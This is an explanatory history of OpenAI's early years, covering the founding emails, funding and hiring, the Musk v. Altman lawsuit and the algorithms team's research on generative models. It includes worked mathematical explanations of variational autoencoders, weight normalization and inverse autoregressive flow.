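# Basic research at early OpenAI: the algorithms team and the shift to large-scale models

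## Machine learning in 2015 and the founding of OpenAI

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with nine researchers and engineers, and in its first years the staff worked in small groups on open questions in machine learning. One of those groups, the algorithms team under Durk Kingma, did basic research, which OpenAI initially called "fundamental research". The team aimed to find new general methods or understanding rather than to build a product or a single demonstration. Between 2017 and 2021, the laboratory moved most of its people, money and computing power to increasingly large models of language and images.

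### Some basic concepts

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Most of the field now uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs a number, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. "Deep learning" means machine learning with networks of many layers.

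Training sets the parameters. They usually start random, so the first answers are useless. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the answers are, and calculus shows which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss slightly. If θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss, one step of the simplest method replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this on batch after batch of data, often millions of times. Compute means the amount of calculation this takes, and also the hardware that does it. The amount of calculation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a network ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, needs about a hundred times as much compute.

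A generative model of pictures learns their distribution, meaning how likely different pictures are, and can then produce new ones, whereas a cat detector only labels pictures. A language model does the same for text, usually by predicting each word or character from the ones before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these predicted probabilities, p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. To write new text, the computer picks a word according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

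In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in some environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward, such as the score. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable, so the agent can learn without being given the right answers. This trial and error can take an enormous number of trials.

Basic research in machine learning typically produces things like a better rule for updating parameters or a new kind of generative model. One person with a few machines can often test such an idea on a small dataset, and anyone who reads the paper can use it. Engineering at scale takes a method that already works and gets as much as possible out of it by adding data, parameters and compute. Much of the difficulty is in splitting one calculation across many processors and keeping it running for weeks, which takes a large team and budget. The two kinds of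 work overlap, since large training runs depend on small inventions and sometimes produce unexpected behaviour. But they need the same people and processors, so a laboratory has to decide how to divide them between the two.

### The field in 2015

Deep learning was decades old by 2015 but had only recently begun to outperform other methods. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto convinced many researchers of its promise when they entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. The network had about 60 million parameters and was trained on two graphics cards. Its top five guesses included the right label about 85% of the time, against about 74% for the runner-up. Deep learning then overtook other methods in speech recognition and machine translation. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014,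 combined neural networks with reinforcement learning to train programs that played dozens of Atari games using only the screen image and the score.

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) contrasted deep learning with earlier work on chess. Researchers had hoped that a machine able to play chess would show the way to human-level intelligence, but found that the winning method, a search through a huge number of moves, was of little use for anything else. Deep learning looked more general because the same kind of network could learn very different algorithms from different data. OpenAI still called the AI of the day "impressive but narrow", declined to guess when human-level AI might arrive, and did not mention compute as an obstacle.

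The people who could do this work were mostly in a few companies. On the day of the launch, Higginbotham (2015) wrote in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that much AI research happened at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, and at universities with close commercial ties. She noted that these companies often published their results, but that commercial interests guided what they worked on. They also offered higher pay than OpenAI, whose first offers were $175,000. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, told Elon Musk in a February 2016 email that DeepMind had offered one of OpenAI's founders $250,000 a year, and that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered another about $1.25 million.

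### From the first emails to the announcement

The idea of a rival to Google appears in the earliest surviving messages. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and the staff would earn start-up-level pay. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

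A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He wanted to begin with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a salary and shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also expected a continuing discussion about which work to release and which to withhold. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

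The board of five was never formed. By 20 November Altman was proposing a Delaware non-profit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever as its first directors and a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator. He also disliked combining a non-profit salary with Y Combinator stock, and thought an ordinary corporation with a non-profit alongside it would probably work better. This remark is interesting given his later lawsuit, but I wouldn't read much into it because it was one line about incentives in a quick reply.

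Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November, Musk told Brockman that this would sound "hopeless" beside the spending of Google and Facebook. He said they should announce $1 billion and that he would cover whatever others did not give. On 8 December, while he and Altman were trading drafts of the opening paragraph of the announcement, Musk said that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

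OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team, and he asked Musk whether he could raise all their salaries. According to a later email from Brockman, the founding staff each got another $100,000 the day after the launch and were asked to ignore all counteroffers.

Sutskever left Google to become research director. The other founding staff besides Brockman were Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Andrej Karpathy, Pamela Vagata, Vicki Cheung and Trevor Blackwell. The co-chairs, Altman and Musk, brought the number of founders to eleven. The advisers were the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the robot-learning researchers Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, the computer scientist Alan Kay, and Vishal Sikka, who ran the Indian software company Infosys. Donors included Infosys,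 Amazon Web Services, Y Combinator's research arm, Altman, Brockman, Musk and the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel. Higginbotham welcomed the project but questioned why it involved nobody from outside the technology business, such as people from Washington or activists worried about unfair algorithms.

These funders had "committed" $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Much less ever arrived, so the pledge is a poor guide to what the early laboratory could afford. In a post written after Musk first sued, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If both figures are close to their limits, the total is about $135 million, or 13.5% of the pledge. Reports of the trial put Musk's contribution at $38 million.

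The promises about openness were also looser than they sounded. Higginbotham reported that OpenAI would make any advances public. In the announcement, OpenAI said only that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. This left OpenAI free to withhold work, as it later did and as Altman's June plan had already allowed. The announcement's wording also differs between copies. In the version now on OpenAI's website, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy that Conn (2015) posted as *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". Conn's copy is dated the day of the launch, so it probably preserves the original wording, which makes safety a limit on how widely the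 founders meant to spread the technology.

### The sources and the lawsuit

The history of these years relies on four kinds of sources. Research papers are the most reliable on what people built and how well it worked, but they seldom explain why a manager gave one project more processors than another. OpenAI's posts do give reasons, in words chosen for recruits, donors and the public. Memoirs and interviews describe daily life at OpenAI, usually years afterwards and from people with reputations at stake. The private emails, including those above, mostly became public because Musk sued OpenAI.

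Musk left the board in 2018 after a quarrel over control of a planned for-profit arm. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, then brought a new case, *Musk v. Altman*, in federal court on 5 August that year. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, the duty to use donated money for the charitable purpose it was given for. When the trial opened, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Musk vs. Altman* that Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission and sought more than $130 billion. He asked for the money to go to OpenAI's non-profit and for both men to be removed. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his gifts had come without conditions, that he had supported a for-profit subsidiary, and that he was now trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

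The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case.

The law allows three years for a claim of this kind, so the outcome depended on what Musk knew before 5 August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* sets out each side's timeline. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, when OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated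 from 2019. The judge had twice refused to decide the matter without a jury because it was a dispute of fact. The jurors found that Musk had known early enough to sue within the limit, as Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*. This finding also defeated his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

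No court has ruled on whether OpenAI abandoned its founding purpose, and the documents do not settle the question. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun" document or contract had emerged after two weeks of testimony. The judge said the case came down to whom the jurors would believe.

The emails are especially valuable because their writers did not expect the public to read them, but both sides chose what to publish. Musk's lawyers put forward messages that suggested a betrayal, and OpenAI responded by posting messages that suggested Musk himself had wanted control and profit-making. In the body of its 2024 post, OpenAI quoted Sutskever telling Musk in January 2016 that it was "totally OK to not share the science" once AI came closer. The quotation there left out the rest of his sentence, which called sharing everything the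 right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term because it helped with recruitment. Some messages also have passages blacked out, and the wording of one of Sutskever's 2017 emails differs slightly between the court exhibit and OpenAI's website.

The emails also contain little about basic research. They are mostly between Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, and deal with money, hiring and control. Kingma appears in the 2015 messages as one of the people Musk congratulated on launch day. Evidence of what his team worked on, and why, has to come from its papers and from what its members said later.

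## How research was organised, 2016–2017

### The technical goals of June 2016

On 20 June 2016, six months after the launch, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk published "OpenAI technical goals" (OpenAI, 2016), a plan for the laboratory's research. They wrote that a "significant fraction" of its research effort was going into fundamental research, but gave no figure. They wanted to keep testing new ideas, especially ones that did not fit their current view of the field, because "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal".

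OpenAI had also formed teams around three projects. One team was trying to get an ordinary, commercially available robot to do basic housework. Another was working towards an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words, and ask for clarification when the description was ambiguous. The third wanted a single agent that could play a wide variety of games. OpenAI hoped the projects would produce general learning algorithms. Techniques for particular robot tasks already existed, so the robot team aimed to make learning reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. Promising language methods existed for translation and answering questions, but not for holding a conversation or fully understanding a document.

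OpenAI planned to judge progress by a single measure, how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments. A program that could only play chess would score badly, however well it played. The environments would come from Gym, OpenAI's toolkit of test problems for reinforcement learning, and would include games, robot tasks and language tasks. They would all send the agent information in the same format and accept the same set of actions, so that one agent could attempt all of them. The founders had a similar idea from the start. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman recalled a vision from November 2015 of an AI that would see the pixels on a screen and use a keyboard and mouse, so that it could help with any sort of task.

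The measure suited the three projects better than it suited basic research. An image model gets no score because it does not act in an environment, and a better rule for updating parameters raises a score only after someone has trained an agent with it. OpenAI argued that the projects and the fundamental research had "shared cores", so progress in one would probably help the others. It expected games in particular to require "significant advances in generative models and reinforcement learning". The argument was reasonable, but it justified basic research by what it would later do for agents, so under this plan anyone who doubted that link would have had little reason to keep funding the research.

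### Ideas, people and computers

The belief behind the plan is clearest in an email exchange from February 2016, which OpenAI (2024) published in a December 2024 post about its quarrel with Musk. On 19 February, Musk wrote that he was surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to figure out "concepts", which did not sound "super hard" to him. He thought DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people elsewhere would notice.

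Sutskever, the research director, replied the same morning that solving concepts would not be enough to reach human-level AI, because other problems also remained. He named unsupervised learning, which means learning from data that nobody has labelled with the right answers; transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to do a different one; and lifetime learning, in which a system goes on learning instead of starting afresh each time. He also thought the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now". He wrote that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", and he believed that top people produce such ideas. He thought massive clusters of computers were well worth getting but played "a less important role".

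If Sutskever was right, a small laboratory could compete with Google, because it could test new ideas on a few machines and the scarce resource was people who could think of them. It also made sense to let those people pursue several directions, since nobody knew which would produce the missing ideas.

He added in a parenthesis that computers might be too slow as well, "but we can't tell". When a method fails in a small experiment, the idea may be wrong or the experiment may be too small, and only a bigger experiment can show which. By the summer of 2017 Sutskever was putting far more weight on hardware.

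Sutskever probably meant it when he told Musk that people mattered most, since he and OpenAI's other leaders told the public much the same thing four months later. But it was also a convenient belief, because Musk was an impatient donor, and OpenAI was then making its first round of full-time offers since its founding and had far fewer processors than Google.

OpenAI's leaders also sought computing power. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply computing worth $60 million at list prices for $10 million over three years. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous", mainly because OpenAI would have had to promote Microsoft's products. Microsoft dropped that condition within days.

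### Hiring and pay

On launch day Musk told the founding staff that recruiting the best people was their most important consideration. He recommended looking at people who had not finished a degree but were "obviously brilliant", and hiring them before they made a breakthrough. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the published correspondence, including this message and the ones about pay.

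Brockman explained the pay scheme to Musk on 21 February 2016. Founding team members, whose pay had risen after the launch, each got $275,000 a year and a small amount of Y Combinator stock. New recruits got $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or Musk's company SpaceX. The bonus depended on a performance review and could range from zero to well over $125,000. Brockman planned to keep salaries mostly flat and reward strong performers through the bonus.

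He was unsure whether this would work, because the people he wanted were so expensive. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, who had invented a well-known type of generative model as a student, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. Facebook was paying another candidate, Andrew Tulloch, $800,000, and he was worried about taking such a large pay cut. Musk replied, "Let's go higher". If OpenAI did not get the best people in the world, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Goodfellow did join, but by January 2018 he was back at Google.

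Under a separate arrangement, Brockman's initial pay was a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's own money, according to the trial report *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He and Altman told Musk about it in 2017, when Musk asked.

Many of the early recruits fit Musk's description. In *Team update*, Brockman welcomed eight people in 2016. Marcin Andrychowicz had three gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, and had worked in deep learning for a year. Rafał Józefowicz had come from competitive programming and finance, and had been in the field for a year and a half. Prafulla Dhariwal, another olympiad medallist, was still an undergraduate at MIT. In August, OpenAI announced that five more people had joined, including Dario Amodei from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Another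 five, three of them doctoral students, were coming for a limited period.

Engineers worked beside the scientists from early on. Jonas Schneider, a recent graduate, did much of the programming for Gym. Scott Gray, who arrived in August 2016, wrote extremely low-level code for graphics processors, and OpenAI described his routines for the basic operations of neural networks as the fastest available. Faster routines let every researcher run more or larger experiments on the same machines, so they help basic research as much as big projects.

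The balance then moved further towards engineering. In January 2017 the laboratory had 45 people, and OpenAI's *Team update* introduced fifteen recruits, as well as seven former interns who had joined full-time. Twelve of the fifteen had been working at technology companies or had founded their own. Bob McGrew, for example, had led engineering and product management at the software company Palantir, and Christopher Berner had run a very large data system at Facebook. Only Ankur Handa and Jakub Pachocki had come from doctoral or postdoctoral research. Erika Reinhardt, from the satellite company Planet Labs, became engineering director to help manage and expand the team.

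By July 2017 OpenAI had 55 people, and Sutskever hoped for 80 by January 2018. It probably missed this target. Lopatto and Field report that the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam testified that 50 or 60 people were at the meeting where Musk said goodbye to the staff in February 2018, though some staff may have been absent. Three of the nine founding staff, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Andrej Karpathy, left in 2017, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, who thinks Pamela Vagata may have stayed for less than a year.

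### Small groups and the attitude to papers

John Schulman, who worked at OpenAI from its founding until 2024, described its early working habits in a December 2025 interview quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*. He called the laboratory "more rag tag, maybe even like an academic group", and said that groups of one to three people followed their own taste and worked on something that would become a paper or a blog post. He was looking back almost ten years, and people tend to remember the early days of a company as freer than they were. Still, his account is consistent with the June 2016 plan and with a staff of 45, which could run a dozen or more such projects at once, even with some people assigned to robots and games.

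In 2016 OpenAI also published Requests for Research, a list of open questions for newcomers who wanted something worthwhile to try and experienced researchers who wanted practice. It published a second list in January 2018. Companies rarely tell outsiders which questions they think are worth answering, though university groups often share such questions with their students.

OpenAI seems to have had little settled management at first. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that it had grown very rapidly in 2016 and had "iterated to a working management structure" in 2017. Sutskever had written in July 2017 that the leaders had learned how to organise the team they had. He added that the laboratory was held back by the number of smart people trying out ideas, though in the same email he asked for more than eight times as many graphics processors.

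Schulman's account is harder to reconcile with an email Brockman wrote on 31 January 2018. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, had sent Musk a chart of submissions to ICLR, a leading deep-learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest American universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the message to OpenAI's leaders, commenting that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied, "We don't encourage paper writing", in an email also included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He explained that OpenAI did not try to maximise the number of accepted papers, although he expected it to have the most accepted papers in the field for each person who submitted any.

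Taken literally, this contradicts the founding announcement, in which OpenAI promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish. It also seems inconsistent with the first job offers, in which Brockman promised to pay for staff to travel to conferences where they were presenting. OpenAI may have changed its policy in the intervening two years. But Brockman was also defending the laboratory against a chart that made it look small, which gave him a reason to say that it didn't compete on that measure. Most likely, researchers kept publishing when they had something to publish, while the leaders no longer cared, or never had, how many papers they produced.

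Brockman preferred to count demonstrations. He told Musk that the past five years had produced two major demonstrations of working systems: DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and OpenAI's own program for one-on-one matches in the video game Dota 2. He wrote that on this measure "we benchmark well". The count excluded papers about better training methods, however widely the methods were used.

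### Musk and the ranking of researchers

During the trial in May 2026, Altman accused Musk of doing "huge damage" to the laboratory's culture. He testified that Musk made Brockman and Sutskever rank the researchers by their accomplishments and "take a chainsaw through a bunch" (Roth, 2026, *Sam Altman says Elon Musk's mind games were damaging OpenAI*). Altman said that researchers need psychological safety and long periods to pursue an idea. A place where people must constantly show results, and lose their jobs if their short-term results are not good enough, "really didn't work" for the research OpenAI went on to do, he said.

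Brockman had already given the court a similar account. He said Musk demanded a list of staff and their contributions, and OpenAI then laid off five to ten people. In his view, the layoffs hurt morale significantly and made recruiting harder (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). With a staff of around 50, that would have been between a tenth and a fifth of the laboratory.

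Altman and Brockman were both defendants and had a strong reason to make Musk look like a bad manager. Former board members also criticised Altman's honesty and integrity at the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). However, the two men agreed on the main point under oath, and Brockman gave a number that former colleagues could easily have disputed.

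Some older evidence supports this. In early text messages, which the court also saw, Sutskever told Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them. He worried that the workplace could become "very stressful" and that this would be hard to stop, since Musk would be paying for it. The messages are valuable because Sutskever wrote them long before any lawsuit, but they describe what he thought might happen, not an actual dismissal. Musk's emails of February 2016, in which he called for urgency and a significant result within nine months, suggest the same impatience, as does an episode Brockman described in court. Musk called an early language model "stupid" and told the researchers building it that "kids on the internet" could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026).

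Brockman's own pay scheme already involved judging people's performance, and a weak performer could lose the whole bonus, so Musk did not introduce the idea of comparing researchers. In his January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only" over pay. He may have meant only people who chose to leave, and he was unlikely to complain about the layoffs to the man who had demanded them. Musk was seldom in the building. Achiam testified that seeing him there was "a bit like seeing Bigfoot through Plexiglass". From June 2017 Sutskever sent him written updates about every two weeks, partly to make better use of his visits. Most staff probably felt Musk's influence through Brockman and Sutskever, who carried out his demands.

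Musk does not seem to have answered this charge in public, but his emails suggest he might say that a small laboratory had to keep only excellent people. He thought OpenAI was "outmanned and outgunned" by much richer rivals, supported higher pay for the best people, and warned against hiring weak ones. In January 2018 he told the other leaders that he respected their abilities but was "not happy with how things have been managed".

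The layoffs probably happened much as Brockman described them. It is far less certain how much they harmed research, because no one has said publicly who was laid off or from which teams. Altman's general argument is plausible for basic research in particular. A group training a game-playing program can report every week that the program beats stronger opponents, while someone looking for a new kind of generative model may have nothing to show for months and then a great deal. A ranking by recent accomplishments would tend to favour the group even if the other researcher was doing better work.

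Musk also had OpenAI staff work at Tesla. Brockman testified that he and three others from OpenAI worked on self-driving there over several months, and that it was "pretty clear" they could not refuse the request. Karpathy, one of the four, stayed at Tesla to run its self-driving programme. Altman testified that Musk's own departure from OpenAI in 2018 boosted morale because the staff disliked his "hardcore" approach (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

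### The place of the algorithms team

Durk Kingma was already well known when he helped found OpenAI. He had co-invented Adam, a widely used rule for updating a network's parameters, and the variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. He was also still a student and did not receive his doctorate from the University of Amsterdam until 2017, so he may have been leading a research team before he finished his degree.

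Kingma writes on his website that he was a research scientist at OpenAI from 2015 to 2018 and "led the Algorithms team, focused on basic research". He wrote or revised this after moving to Anthropic in 2024, so the wording may date from years after the work. In his Google profile, Kingma, who joined the company in 2018, mentions being on OpenAI's founding team but not the algorithms team.

His team presumably did part of the fundamental research that OpenAI described in a June 2016 post, but OpenAI mentioned teams there only for the three projects. The algorithms team may have existed by then without a name, or it may have formed with the management structure of 2017.

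OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the algorithms team's members. In posts welcoming new staff, it linked McGrew with robotics and several engineers with Gym and other software, but it named nobody as a member of the algorithms team. The best substitute is to look at who wrote papers with Kingma, such as Dhariwal, his co-author on Glow, a 2018 image model. This is only a rough guide, because the laboratory's groups were small and informal, and people could easily write a paper with someone from another team.

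The leaders also told Musk little about the team's work. In the surviving updates of June and July 2017, Sutskever reported on Dota 2, robots, agents that learned by competing with each other, and images designed to fool neural networks. In June he described much of the rest as "a few more cool smaller projects". He did not mention generative models in either month, although part of one July message is blacked out. He may have chosen what would interest Musk, and several items came with a video.

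In an email of January 2018, Brockman listed eight breakthroughs that practitioners admired. One was the variational autoencoder, and he noted that its inventor, Kingma, now worked at OpenAI. He credited Sutskever with two others, in image recognition and machine translation. All three dated from before Kingma and Sutskever joined OpenAI, and none of the eight came from work done there.

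## The algorithms team and generative models, 2016–2018

Most of the papers Kingma wrote at OpenAI deal with how a computer can learn the structure of unlabelled data. The image-recognition systems of 2015 learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand. Labelling is slow and expensive, while unlabelled photographs, recordings and text are almost free.

A generative model can learn from such data without labels. To give realistic pictures a high probability and random noise a low one, it has to capture how edges, textures and objects fit together. *Generative models*, a June 2016 post about four OpenAI projects of this kind, said that one of the laboratory's core aspirations was to develop algorithms that give computers an understanding of the world. Two years later, *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) gave more practical reasons for building such models. A system that had already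 learned from unlabelled data might need fewer examples for its next task and cope better with unfamiliar inputs. An agent could also plan inside a learned model of the world before acting in the real one.

A model that can produce data may not understand it. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a generative model can be perfect and still have an arbitrarily bad internal representation of its data. It might produce flawless faces even though none of its internal variables corresponded to a smile or a hair colour. Several of the OpenAI papers therefore tried to get accurate probabilities and a useful representation from the same model.

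Authorship gives a rough idea of who belonged to the algorithms team. Kingma co-wrote all five main papers discussed here, Tim Salimans four, Xi Chen three, and Prafulla Dhariwal and Ilya Sutskever two each. Kingma, Salimans, Chen and Dhariwal were probably the team's core. Sutskever directed all of OpenAI's research, and Chen was also at the University of California, Berkeley, so neither necessarily counted as a member.

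### The variational autoencoder

The group started with the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and his doctoral adviser, Max Welling, introduced at the University of Amsterdam in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE treats each picture x as the result of two random steps. The first draws a list of hidden numbers z, called the code, from a simple distribution p(z). The second draws the picture from a distribution p(x|z), which a neural network called the decoder computes from the code. For a face, the code might record the pose and the lighting.

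Training should make the real pictures as probable as possible, but the probability of a picture is a sum over every code that could have produced it:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz

Nobody can compute this exactly with a neural network inside the integral. Guessing codes at random does not help much, because almost all of them fit any given picture badly. Kingma and Welling added a second network, the encoder, which takes a picture and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over the codes likely to have produced it. They could then replace log p(x) with a lower bound that is much easier to compute.

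The derivation takes a few lines. By the definition of conditional probability, p(x) = p(x,z) / p(z|x) for any code z. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(z|x), gives

log p(x) = [log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + [log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)]

Now average both sides over codes drawn from the encoder. The left side does not contain z, so it stays the same. The average of the second bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, from q(z|x) to the true distribution p(z|x). It measures how much two distributions differ, equals zero when they are identical and is never negative. The average of the first bracket must therefore be a lower bound on log p(x). Writing p(x,z) as p(z) p(x|z) turns this bound, L, into

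L = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E means the average over the encoder's codes. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the picture from its code. The second is a charge for the information in the code. Suppose the code is a single number, p(z) is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for some picture the encoder outputs a bell curve with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. The charge is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), or about 0.82 nats. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

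Training needs the slope of L with respect to the encoder's parameters, but the code is drawn at random, and the computer cannot differentiate through a random draw. Kingma and Welling therefore wrote the code as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a fixed bell curve. All the randomness is now in ε, which does not depend on the parameters, so the computer can differentiate through μ and σ as usual. With batches of 100 examples, one draw of ε per example was enough.

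The bound falls short of the true log p(x) by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), which measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from the true one. In the basic VAE, the encoder outputs a separate bell curve for each number in the code, so it cannot represent correlations, such as two numbers being either both high or both low. The true distribution is usually more complicated, which makes the bound looser.

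### Weight normalization

The first of the OpenAI papers dealt with training in general. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by a list of parameters w, called weights. This list has a length and a direction, like an arrow, and an ordinary training step changes both at once. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, separated them by writing

w = g · v / ‖v‖

where the single number g sets the length and v sets only the direction. The computer then trains g and v instead of w. The network can represent the same functions as before, but training takes a different path through them.

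With weight normalization, the slope with respect to v is always at right angles to v, so by Pythagoras's theorem each step of plain gradient descent makes v longer. If the step is c times as long as v, the new v is √(1 + c²) times as long as the old one. Steps that are too large make v grow quickly, which shrinks the slope and makes the following steps smaller. Networks with weight normalization therefore tolerate a much wider range of step sizes. The argument does not strictly apply to optimisers such as Adam, but Salimans and Kingma found the same behaviour with them in practice.

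The main alternative was batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output using its average and spread over the current batch of examples. Each example's result then depends on the others in the batch, which adds noise. This noise does little harm in image recognition but can disrupt reinforcement learning and some generative models.

Salimans and Kingma tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Weight normalization clearly sped up training with almost no extra computation, whereas batch normalization made each pass about 16% slower. But the finished network with weight normalization was no more accurate, with an error of 8.46%, compared with 8.43% for the ordinary network and 8.05% with batch normalization. The best result, 7.31%, came from combining weight normalization with a reduced form of batch normalization that only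 subtracts the averages. In Atari games, they could not get batch normalization to work without impractically large batches. Weight normalization raised the best Space Invaders score from 1,779 to 2,179 and left the Breakout score about the same.

The gains were moderate, but anyone could get them by changing a few lines of code. Salimans and Kingma made the method their default for new networks, and colleagues at OpenAI soon used it in their own image models.

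### Changing variables, and inverse autoregressive flow

The next paper returned to the VAE's crude encoder. The remedy was a flow, a chain of reversible functions that bends a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping track of the probabilities. Flows depend on the change-of-variables formula. If a reversible function turns x into z, then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

Here dz/dx is the table of slopes of each component of z with respect to each component of x. Its determinant, det, measures how much the function stretches or shrinks a small region around x. Total probability has to stay at 1, so the density halves where the function doubles a region's area.

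For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and follow the standard bell curve, so that p(z) = e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) / (2π). Define x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂. Running the function backwards from x = (1, 3) gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The density of z there is e^(−1)/(2π), or about 0.0585. The table of slopes for the backwards function has rows (1, 0) and (−½, ½), and its determinant is ½, so the density of x is about 0.0585 × ½ = 0.0293. Unlike z₁ and z₂, x₁ and x₂ are dependent, since x₂ tends to be large when x₁ is.

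The top right entry of the table is zero because z₁ depends only on x₁, and this makes the determinant easier to compute. A table with zeros everywhere above its diagonal is called triangular, and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. For a general table, computing the determinant takes work that grows with the cube of the number of variables, which is impractical for large images. The shortcut still works if x₂ = t(z₁) + s(z₁)·z₂, where s and t are neural networks of any complexity, as long as s is never zero. The determinant is then 1/s.

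Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, needed a flow that worked with codes of thousands of numbers. An autoregressive model was an obvious candidate because it can express very complicated dependencies. It produces each number yᵢ from the earlier ones and some noise εᵢ:

yᵢ = μᵢ(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) + σᵢ(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) · εᵢ

But it has to produce the numbers one after another, and VAE training needs new codes for every picture at every step. Kingma and colleagues noticed that a graphics processor can compute every εᵢ in the inverse, εᵢ = (yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, at the same time, because all the y's are already available. The table of slopes is triangular, so the logarithm of its determinant is −Σ log σᵢ.

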